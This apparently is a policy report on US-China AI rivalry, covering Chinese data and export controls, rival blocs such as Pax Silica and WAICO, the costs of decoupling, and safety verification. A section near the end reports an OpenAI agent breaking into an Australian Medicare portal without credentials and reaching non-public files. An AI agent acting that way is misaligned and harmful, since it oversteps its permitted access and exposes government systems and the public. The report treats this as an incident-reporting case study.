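Two 2021 laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, restrict what data companies may send out of China. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad personal data on more than a million people in a year, or 10,000 if the data are sensitive. It also needs one to export any "important data", a category that officials define. A foreign company that wanted to train a medical model on records from several large Chinese hospitals would almost certainly need approval.

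China restricts technology as well as data. In August 2020 it began requiring an export licence for systems that recommend content to users. The United States was then trying to force the sale of TikTok, whose value lies largely in its recommendation system, so the change gave Beijing a say in any deal.

China's limits on travel by AI staff are known more from press reports than from published law. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Straits Times later reported that China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies.

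The best-documented case is Manus, a developer of AI agents that was founded in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The authorities had also opened investigations into whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June they tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. By October Manus had split from Meta and raised $500 million, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

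Manus survived the order, but other founders will have noticed that moving to Singapore does not put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Two months after the order, a deputy head of the same commission condemned closed approaches to technology at the launch of the June white paper (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

### China's justification

When China announced the rare earth rules of October 2025, the Commerce Ministry called such controls an "internationally common practice". In its statement, carried in CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), the ministry said that foreign organisations had endangered China's security by passing Chinese rare earths to military users. It promised licences for applications that complied with the rules, and it exempted humanitarian goods. The Foreign Ministry had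 said that the April controls were non-discriminatory and did not target any country.

The controls have a legal basis in China's Export Control Law of 2020 and detailed regulations of 2024. Whether they comply with world trade rules is less certain, because governments disagree about how far the national security exception extends. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2014 over earlier limits on rare earth exports, but it had defended those limits as conservation measures.

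The claim that China's export controls do not discriminate between countries is true of some of them. The April licences and Notice 61 apply to every destination, but Notice 46 has the United States in its title. In February 2026 China also put Japanese companies on its export control and watch lists, and defended this as a way to curb Japan's "remilitarization".

The security argument is strongest for the ban on sales to the US military, which China has kept throughout the trade truce, and weak for the measures it has suspended. If selling gallium to American chipmakers endangers China, it is hard to see why China would suspend the restrictions for two months at a time while negotiators discuss tariffs. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, described the latest extension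 as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", which suggests that the measures are a bargaining chip.

Chinese officials also present some restrictions as responses to foreign ones, and the timing supports this. China announced the gallium and germanium licences three days after the Netherlands restricted exports of some ASML machines in June 2023. Notice 46 came one day after Washington restricted sales to 140 Chinese companies and organisations, and the April 2025 licences came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The October rules came ten days after the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. By August 2026 Beijing was saying so explicitly. It tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and called the step necessary retaliation for American restrictions, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置*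 (2026), a summary by a Japanese centre for export control research.

But retaliation cannot explain all of China's restrictions. China has listed rare earth technologies as prohibited or restricted exports since 2001, two decades before the American controls on AI chips. Its approval rule for chatbots is mainly meant to control information and would exist even without those controls. A dispute with the United States also does not justify requiring a German company to get Beijing's permission to supply a Dutch one.

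### The American version of the same argument

Washington defends its chip controls in almost the same words, as protection against military use of civilian technology. China seems to have studied the American rules closely. Geopolitechs reported that people called Notice 61 China's version of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control some goods made abroad with American technology. Notice 61's clause on companies at least half owned by a listed company is nearly identical to the American rule issued ten days earlier.

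American law usually covers a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations, whereas China set its limit at 0.1 per cent. But these figures make US controls look narrower than they are, because the American foreign direct product rule has no minimum share.

Both governments have also traded away measures that they said were necessary for security. In the same truce, China suspended its October rules and the United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies. The United States later let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security therefore applies to both countries.

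China can fairly reply that the United States imposed controls earlier and has withheld more from China than China has withheld in return, since most of China's October 2025 measures had not taken effect when it suspended them. But the American controls fall mainly on China and a few other countries, while China's April 2025 licensing requirements apply to all countries, including those with no part in the dispute.

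China has a better record than the United States of keeping its AI models open. When the US government briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to switch them off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The Chinese government has held meetings about similar restrictions but has not yet imposed any.

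## Are other countries choosing sides?

Most of the world's countries have not joined a US-led or Chinese-led AI group. Most governments that have joined are on only one side, but many still use technology from both. The United States has begun telling its partners that they cannot belong to both sides, though no country appears to have left either one so far.

### Who has signed what

The table shows who had joined Pax Silica, the San Francisco Declaration, WAICO and the Kyoto Vision (a US-led statement on science) by early December 2026.

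| Countries | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Kyoto Vision | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | December 2025 | November 2026 | October 2026 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2026 | November 2026 | October 2026 | No |
| Australia, Israel | December 2025 | November 2026 | No | No |
| Qatar | January 2026 | November 2026 | No | No |
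| India | February 2026 | November 2026 | No | No |
| Argentina, Chile, Germany, Greece | June 2026 | No | October 2026 | No |
| Italy | July 2026 | No | October 2026 | No |
| Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Netherlands, Panama | June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Finland, Sweden and two others | Before the June 2026 summit | No | No | No |
| Bulgaria, Cyprus, New Zealand, Poland | No | No | October 2026 | No |
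| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | No | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Indonesia | No | No | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| China, Brazil, Malaysia, Russia, South Africa, Vietnam and 30 others | No | No | No | July 2026 or later |

On paper, the two camps barely overlap. Kazakhstan is the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Indonesia is the only other WAICO member to have endorsed any of the three American texts, and none of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration belongs to WAICO.

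But the camps are also fairly small. Together the four lists cover about 65 countries, or a third of the UN's members. Even if the EU's signature counts for all 27 of its member states, about 110 countries have joined none of the camps.

The Kyoto Vision is the weakest evidence of loyalty in the table. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the work on it, and ministers endorsed it at a science forum in Japan in early October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists its three themes as new ways of funding research, wider access for researchers to AI tools and computing, and support for young scientists. A government could support all three and still buy all its technology from Huawei. India, Australia, Israel and Qatar did not endorse it, but all four signed the San Francisco Declaration six weeks later, so their absence hardly shows opposition.

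Regional groups are divided too. Seven of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN have joined WAICO, while Singapore helped found Pax Silica. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) argue that the region can keep dealing with both powers but needs to organise itself first.

### The Group of 77

The Group of 77, whose members are developing countries, has not taken a side between Pax Silica and WAICO. Its foreign ministers met in New York on 25 September 2026. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), they reaffirmed the UN's "central role" in dealing with global challenges and complained that trade, finance and technology still produce inequitable results. At a Havana summit three years earlier, the group had rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries.

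This is close to what China says, and the group issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". But the group has made its complaint about technology since it was founded in 1964, so the complaint is not a response to Pax Silica. Four signatories of the San Francisco Declaration (India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are members of the group. They evidently see no contradiction between asking for a fairer system at the UN and joining an American supply chain initiative. China can cite the Group of 77 in support of a larger UN role, but not as an ally against the declaration.

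### Are middle powers "joining everything"?

The "joining everything" finding that Science and Technology Daily quoted against the declaration came from a September 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The table does not support that finding for the two rival groups. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates have joined only the American group, while Brazil and South Africa have joined only the Chinese one.

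The claim is more accurate if "everything" includes the G20, the UN's new bodies and the series of international AI summits. Most middle powers take part in those, but so does China, and so has the United States for the most part. Participation is therefore not evidence that a country is hedging between the two.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* offers a reason why the signatures are so one-sided. It argues that middle powers such as Japan and South Korea back a US-convened framework, despite growing doubts about whether they can trust the United States, because they have not built one of their own. The EU is a partial exception. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* predicts that it will stay in Pax Silica while continuing to regulate AI and build its own technology, an approach it calls "managed duality".

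Hedging is much more common in what countries buy and use. Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and its state-backed AI company, Humain, unveiled a platform in September that runs on a Chinese open model, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story. In the same story, Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to the Indonesian government, said of the two sides, "We should be able to be part of both".

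The two powers make this mixing easier by offering different things. The Israeli think tank INSS (2026) describes an American strategy based on controlling the most important technologies and a Chinese one based on access, training and infrastructure. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* explains how Huawei sells governments a package of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance. A weaker chip can still be attractive if it comes with all of that from a supplier that already knows the national network and the relevant ministries.

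Countries also have more than two suppliers to choose from. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, another CSIS analysis, Dhanani (2026) points out that India and the Gulf states now offer AI technology to poorer countries too.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining both sides. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

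The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) stressed infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, and noted that no other country in the region had joined. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev talked about status instead. He sat beside Xi Jinping, opened his speech in Mandarin and said, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the country needs both powers' technology and wants a say in the rules.

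Most of Kazakhstan's advanced AI technology is American:

- Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips.
- Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on open weights from Meta.
- Google Cloud has agreed to run part of its network from Astana.
- Firebird, an American company that works with Nvidia, is helping to develop a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The government plans 100,000 chips there and an investment of $10 billion.

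China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure, but Bitabar found the full extent of its role harder to establish. Chinese companies also invest heavily in the wider economy. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. That money has already been invested, while most of the $10 billion for Ekibastuz is still only planned.

Kazakhstan depends on the United States mainly for chips. Well before Pax Silica existed, its first supercomputer started late because it had to wait for an American export licence. In return, Kazakhstan can offer cheap electricity and minerals that the United States wants to buy from somewhere other than China. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg announced plans for a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting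 allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported. The United States would therefore also lose something by expelling Kazakhstan.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has already had to choose, although the pressure fell on a company, G42. The Abu Dhabi AI firm used to buy Huawei equipment and invest in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that advanced chips or know-how might reach China through it. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. It also sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with the backing of the American and Emirati governments.

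The Emirates benefited from the choice. In May 2025 it and the United States announced plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42. Washington loosened its chip controls on the Emirates again in 2026 after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If the headline is right, the Emirates got chips for general political loyalty, a less predictable standard than anything in a declaration.

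Yet G42 did not rule out Chinese models. In September 2025, the company and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Washington had pressed G42 about equipment, investments and the risk of leaks to China. A Chinese model that anyone can download raises fewer of those concerns when it runs on American chips in Abu Dhabi.

Pax Silica also needs the Emirates. The Atlantic Council attributes the membership of the Emirates and Qatar to their energy and large state investment funds. It expects any new member to likewise fill a gap in the group's capabilities.

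### India

India has kept more distance from China than the Emirates have. It has banned hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, since a deadly border clash in 2020. The government's subsidised compute programme relies mainly on Nvidia chips. In late 2025, Google announced plans to invest $15 billion in the country, and Microsoft announced plans to invest $17.5 billion.

Minerals were probably another reason India joined Pax Silica, since its carmakers had struggled to get Chinese magnets after Beijing introduced licences in April 2025. India signed soon after Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar attended an American-led meeting on critical minerals, according to Lokmat Times (2026).

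Even so, India has not cut itself off from Chinese AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. India also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China uses to promote its AI partnerships. It can therefore discuss AI with Beijing regularly without joining WAICO.

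### Singapore

Singapore has signed all three American texts and says it is considering joining WAICO. No signatory of the San Francisco Declaration has joined WAICO, so a Singaporean application would test American policy much more than Kazakhstan's membership does. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica six months after it began, but Singapore is a founder. Many American technology companies also run their Asian business from Singapore, and Anthropic is setting up an office there.

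Singapore already combines American investment with Chinese technology, including a regional language model based on Qwen. Its membership of Pax Silica has not spared it from American suspicion. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States put it on the list of places that need a licence for advanced chips. Singapore therefore has reason to question what it gains from loyalty to Washington, but also to avoid giving Washington more grounds for suspicion.

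None of these four governments appears to have replied publicly to Mao Ning's statement, and they had little to gain from doing so. Agreeing with her would have embarrassed three of them a day after they signed the declaration, and Kazakhstan benefits from keeping quiet about how the two groups fit together.

### Washington's draft letter

The clearest attempt to make governments choose is a letter that the US State Department drafted in the summer of 2026. The draft warns the 35 signatories of June's statement on AI regulation, including the members of Pax Silica, that the United States will exclude them from its coalition if they also join China's framework. Reuters reported on it on 14 August, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China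 AI alliances* quotes the letter's main argument: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." At the time of these reports, the department had not sent the letter and could still change it.

bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were both dismissing the US pressure. Uzbekistan belongs only to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) but wants to work more closely with the United States.

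By October the State Department was making the argument in public, telling the Associated Press that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision" for the technology. The word "substantively" leaves some room for interpretation. WAICO was still waiting for ratifications, so its members had little to engage in, and Kazakhstan could argue that a signature alone did not count. Washington had also just accepted Kazakhstan and Indonesia as endorsers of the Kyoto Vision, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against WAICO members.

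The letter is nonetheless the best evidence so far for China's complaint about exclusive groups. Neither Pax Silica text stops a member from joining another organisation, so the letter would add a condition that Kazakhstan had not accepted when it signed. WAICO has no equivalent condition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes this difference to Washington already having many allies, while Beijing has to win countries over. He says this gives "swing countries" some power over both.

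### What could end dual membership

If Washington forces countries to choose, it will most likely do so through chip licences, because it already issues them and can attach conditions without negotiating a new agreement. The November cloud rule sets a threshold of about 330 B200 chips, which shows how strict a condition can be. Kazakhstan's planned site at Ekibastuz would have 100,000 chips, many of them newer and faster. If it operated as one data centre, renting even 0.3 per cent of its capacity to Chinese customers could put its chip supply at risk. Under this rule, Kazakhstan could stay in WAICO but could not sell much compute to China, the organisation's largest member.

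American allies face similar conditions. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory chip makers, have factories in China that use American equipment. Since the start of 2026, they have relied on yearly American approvals to keep supplying those factories.

Security rules for data centres could have a similar effect. A government that wants American chips might have to remove Chinese network equipment, check who its customers are and let inspectors see its records. In 2020 the United States changed British policy on mobile networks without a treaty or a vote. That January, Britain decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G system, despite American objections. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials said they could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's supplies, and in July Britain ordered its phone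 companies to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

A security rule that covered models would be far more disruptive. American chip controls mainly restrict who uses the hardware, not which model runs on it. If a licence barred Chinese models, Humain would have to replace its new platform, and Singapore would have to rebuild its regional model on another base. Washington could probably check for Chinese models in a few large data centres, but not on the thousands of ordinary computers that can run a smaller model.

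Technical standards would push countries toward a side more slowly. Such standards could come from PaxPass, an application that Helberg announced in June to speed AI-related goods through ports, with $50 million in American funding. If WAICO's members adopted a different system for checking the same cargo, a country in both groups, such as Kazakhstan, would have to run two. That would be a nuisance but not a reason to leave either group.

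Incompatible chips and models would be more serious. Nvidia and Huawei each have their own software for programming their chips, and developers have to adapt a model before it runs well on either. Most leading Chinese open models run on Nvidia chips, so Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates can combine the two. If Chinese developers wrote their best models only for Huawei's chips, those countries would have to build a second set of data centres or do without the models.

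## What would rival blocs cost in growth and safety?

If the AI supply chain split into an American and a Chinese bloc, most countries would probably lose between a fraction of 1 per cent and 2 per cent of their income. A complete break in trade would cost some regions several times as much, and poorer countries would lose the most. The loss of safety is harder to estimate, but neither bloc could enforce its limits on the other's developers.

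### Paying twice

A chipmaker spends billions of dollars before it sells the first chip of a new generation, and it spreads that cost over as many buyers as possible. Splitting the market in two means buyers pay for the same work twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a new AI chip and building its factory costs $30 billion, and that each chip then costs $5,000 to make. Buyers worldwide want 6 million chips. One supplier could serve them all, or two blocs could each build their own factory.

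| Invented example | One market | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 6 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Share of fixed cost per chip | $5,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Full cost per chip | $10,000 | $12,500 | $20,000 |
| Extra cost compared with one market | None | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Together the blocs pay an extra $30 billion, and the smaller one pays two-thirds of it. In practice both would buy fewer chips at these prices. They would also miss the usual benefit of a second supplier, because the two factories would never compete for the same customer.

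Smaller markets also discourage research, since a company with fewer customers earns less from each invention. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models this effect for American chipmakers, in scenarios up to a complete ban on sales to China. Finally, ideas spread more slowly, because engineers learn a good deal from foreign machines and parts and lose that source when imports stop.

### What economists estimate

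In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2023) model the most drastic case, dividing the world into Western and Eastern blocs by foreign policy and making trade between them prohibitively expensive. In their model, companies get new ideas from the foreign goods they buy, so a poor country that loses its richer trading partners also falls behind in technology. Without this assumption, the losses are much smaller. Moving Latin America and the Caribbean from the Western bloc to the Eastern one significantly increases the region's losses.

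Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, studied American export controls on dual-use goods for China. Using patent citations to track how ideas spread, they estimated that a 10 per cent fall in trade reduces the flow of knowledge by roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Chinese companies respond to the controls by doing more research, but not enough to replace the knowledge they lose. American companies do less research because they have lost customers.

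Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model AI directly, treating chips, data centres and model weights as a separate kind of capital that crosses borders. They assume that investing abroad gets more expensive as the political distance between two countries grows. In their model, the resulting losses grow faster than that distance and are larger for countries that are behind in AI, which need foreign capital and technology to catch up. Poorer households lose more than rich ones because they depend on wages and have few savings.

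| Model | What divides | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Góes and Bekkers | All trade between two blocs | Up to 12 per cent of welfare in some regions |
| Góes and Bekkers | Electronics only | 0.4 to 1.9 per cent of welfare |
| Ma and colleagues | US exports of dual-use goods to China | 0.39 per cent of real income in China, 0.06 per cent in the United States |

The electronics estimate is probably the best guide to a split in the AI supply chain. It may be too high for AI because, in the model, ideas spread through trade in goods, while anyone can read a research paper or download Qwen without importing anything. But it also relies on past growth rates. If AI raises productivity much faster than earlier technologies did, a country that gets it a few years late will lose more than estimated.

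Ma and colleagues also calculated which trade policy towards China would be best for the United States. If Washington cared only about American income, it would subsidise exports to China in sectors such as information technology, raising American income by 3.95 per cent and Chinese income by 6.49 per cent. If it also wanted to make China poorer, it would block those exports, and American income would rise by only 1.43 per cent. On these figures, holding China back costs the United States about 2.5 per cent of its income. The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that China does not retaliate, so the difference between the two policies is more useful than either figure alone.

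### Countries in between

Economists disagree about how countries outside the blocs would fare. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the reduction in their GDP growth at 10.7 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent worldwide. These figures cover all trade and finance, not just AI. By contrast, *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that "connector" economies, which keep trade and technology links with several partners, could end up better off than if the world had never divided.

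Both results may be right for different degrees of division. In the model by Toledo and Montes-Rojas, a connector gains most when the blocs are moderately hostile, because it handles business they no longer do directly with each other. The gain shrinks as the break becomes complete. Kazakhstan and Singapore therefore have an economic reason to want some rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but not so much that either forbids them to deal with the other.

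### When a second supplier is worth the money

The extra money spent on a separate supply chain also protects a bloc against a supplier who stops deliveries. In the invented example, the larger bloc pays $10 billion extra for its own factory. Suppose losing its only foreign supplier would cost it $200 billion. The factory is worth building if the chance of a cut-off during the life of the chip is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of $200 billion is $10 billion. For the smaller bloc, which pays $20 billion extra, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent.

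If the larger bloc could instead spend $2 billion on a stockpile that halved the damage, the stockpile would be the better choice whenever the chance of a cut-off was between 2 and 8 per cent. The factory would be worth its higher price only if the chance was above 8 per cent.

The chance of a cut-off is not small, because each power has restricted supplies to the other several times since 2022. The magnet shortage that stopped car production in 2025 showed how much damage the lack of a cheap part can do. So the case for insurance is strong for goods that a buyer cannot replace quickly, such as refined rare earths, but much weaker for ordinary components with many makers.

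Insurance also does not justify every policy that governments defend with it. The John Quincy Adams Society's *Resilience Without Decoupling* points out that American chip policy mixes two aims, securing America's own supplies and denying advanced technology to China. A new refinery in Australia helps secure supplies, but refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China serves only to deny it technology, and it gives Beijing a reason to hold back minerals.

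A country that needs its rival less is harder to blackmail, but it also has less to lose from a conflict. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models this trade-off for the United States and China. In the model, how much the two countries trade affects how much they would lose in a war. Those potential losses affect what each side will concede to avoid war and the risk that talks fail.

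The two powers could also protect themselves more cheaply by agreement. *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war* (Bown, 2026) suggests that they bargain over their dependence on each other as governments once bargained over tariffs, with each giving up some of its dominance if the other does the same. For example, China might accept more foreign refining of rare earths if the United States accepted more Chinese chipmaking. Neither government has shown much interest in such a trade, but it would probably cost both less than building everything twice.

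### Rivalry and testing

A developer that spends three months testing a model gives its competitors that time to win customers. Governments face a similar problem if they think strict rules would put their own companies behind. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on checking compliance with AI agreements, quotes the exchange to show why such checks matter.

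There is some evidence that this fear has already weakened regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that American technology lobbyists argued in Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and that senior legislators of both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter rules, while some in China argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

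However, this evidence is about lawmakers, and developers have plenty of reasons to hurry even without a foreign rival. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers from the same city. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the two companies came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not. Ending the division into blocs would remove one excuse for cutting tests but leave commercial competition in place.

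The argument about excluded states is stronger. If the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed never to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, Moonshot could still release one, and people in all ten countries could download it. Likewise, if only WAICO's members accepted such a limit, developers elsewhere could still release a model that people in WAICO countries could download.

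### Small agreements and broad ones

The case for starting with a small group is that like-minded governments agree faster. They share more information, trust each other's inspectors and can write detailed rules without a hostile member weakening them. Once the rules work, others can join. Several cases in arms control and export control test this argument.

| Arrangement | Founders | Was the main rival a founder? | What happened later |
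|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949 | United States and Western allies | No | Ended in 1994; Russia helped found its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Yes | More than 100 countries signed, but China and France refused |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union | Yes | Grew to 48 members; China joined in 2004 |
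| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The G7 countries | No | Grew to 35 members, including Russia; China applied in 2004 but has not got in |

In July 1963 just three governments finished the text of the nuclear test ban treaty in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a wider ban. But the three were not like-minded, and the treaty was worth having because it bound the Soviet Union, which was doing much of the testing. China stayed out of the treaty and exploded its first nuclear bomb, in the atmosphere, the following year.

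The Missile Technology Control Regime is the best precedent for a group of like-minded states that starts alone and admits others later. It also shows how such a group can put pressure on an outsider. After American sanctions, China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, but the next year the United States concluded that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan and imposed sanctions again.

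Groups like CoCom and the Missile Technology Control Regime could start without their rivals because they controlled exports. Sellers can withhold goods without the buyer's consent, but they cannot limit what another country does with technology it already has. A group like Pax Silica could coordinate chip sales without China, but a limit on dangerous models would need China's agreement because Chinese developers already make models close to the best.

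In a broad agreement, though, one member can often block the rest. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia has held up changes to its list of controlled goods since invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies responded by coordinating new controls outside the arrangement. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a wider shift from limited controls that many countries shared to broad ones that single governments impose and then trade away in negotiations.

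The test ban suggests that safety limits should start with a small group that includes both leading powers. The official US–China dialogue on AI could become such a group. Other governments would have good reason to dislike this, since two countries would be writing rules for everyone else, but the rules they could join would at least cover the most capable models.

### What the Medicare breach showed

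On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it used a public reporting page to make the server run its instructions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

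The Australian government learned of this 84 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, allows the delay to be divided up:

- OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach. It found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.
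- It then took nearly four more weeks to tell Australia. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments.
- Australian officials lost further time. Somebody read the email the next day, but the agency did not alert the country's cyber intelligence service until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

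OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

A reporting rule would have shortened only part of this delay, because OpenAI did not know about the breach for eight weeks of it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* compares the existing rules. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a limit of about 72 hours, and China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. If OpenAI had been required to warn Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the warning would have come more than three weeks earlier.

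Under these laws, reports also go mainly to domestic authorities, which does little to help a victim abroad. Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of Pax Silica, yet its warning came in a company's email to a general inbox. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September would not have covered this case, because Australia is not a party.

A similar breach between rivals would be more dangerous. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital system during a test, Chinese officials could not easily tell an accident from an attack by the US government. A prompt report with a named contact could prevent retaliation. Swedish monitors detected the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 before Moscow announced it. Only five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union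 both signed. The convention requires them to tell other countries about radiation that may cross a border, but not to hand over reactor designs.

### What rivals can share

An incident report can be just as limited. It would need to state when the agent acted, which systems it reached, how it got in and whether it is still active. The victim does not need the model's weights or training data to fix the vulnerability.

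*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation on safety work could make AI more capable overall, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. It judges common protocols and research on checking compliance to be easier areas for cooperation than shared computing infrastructure or joint testing of models.

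Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are relatively safe to share because they record what both sides already know. Test methods are safe to share only in part. American and Chinese scientists could agree that developers must test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and agree on how many attempts a tester gets and what result counts as a failure. But a weapon-maker might learn something from the test questions, and the results would show a rival what a country's models can do. Each country could keep its questions and results secret and still use the common method.

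In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Dong asks for more in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong wants scientists from both countries to work out which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should provide, and how outsiders could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets.

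### Checking a rival's data centres

That last task is the subject of a growing field of research. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to establish both that a country is telling the truth about the data centres it has declared and that it has not hidden others.

A check on a declared data centre might begin with a Chinese developer stating which model it trained, on what data and with which code. Devices on the cables between its chips would record the traffic. A small computer cluster secured by both countries would then rerun random parts of the training and compare the results with the record. Power meters would show whether the chips also did undeclared work. If everything matched, inspectors could run the agreed safety tests on the declared model without taking a copy home.

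Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways of gathering evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. A determined government could probably get around the technical methods, and much of the equipment does not exist yet. Each side will also suspect any recording device containing a processor that the other side could have tampered with. The *Fingerprinting* paper proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without such a processor.

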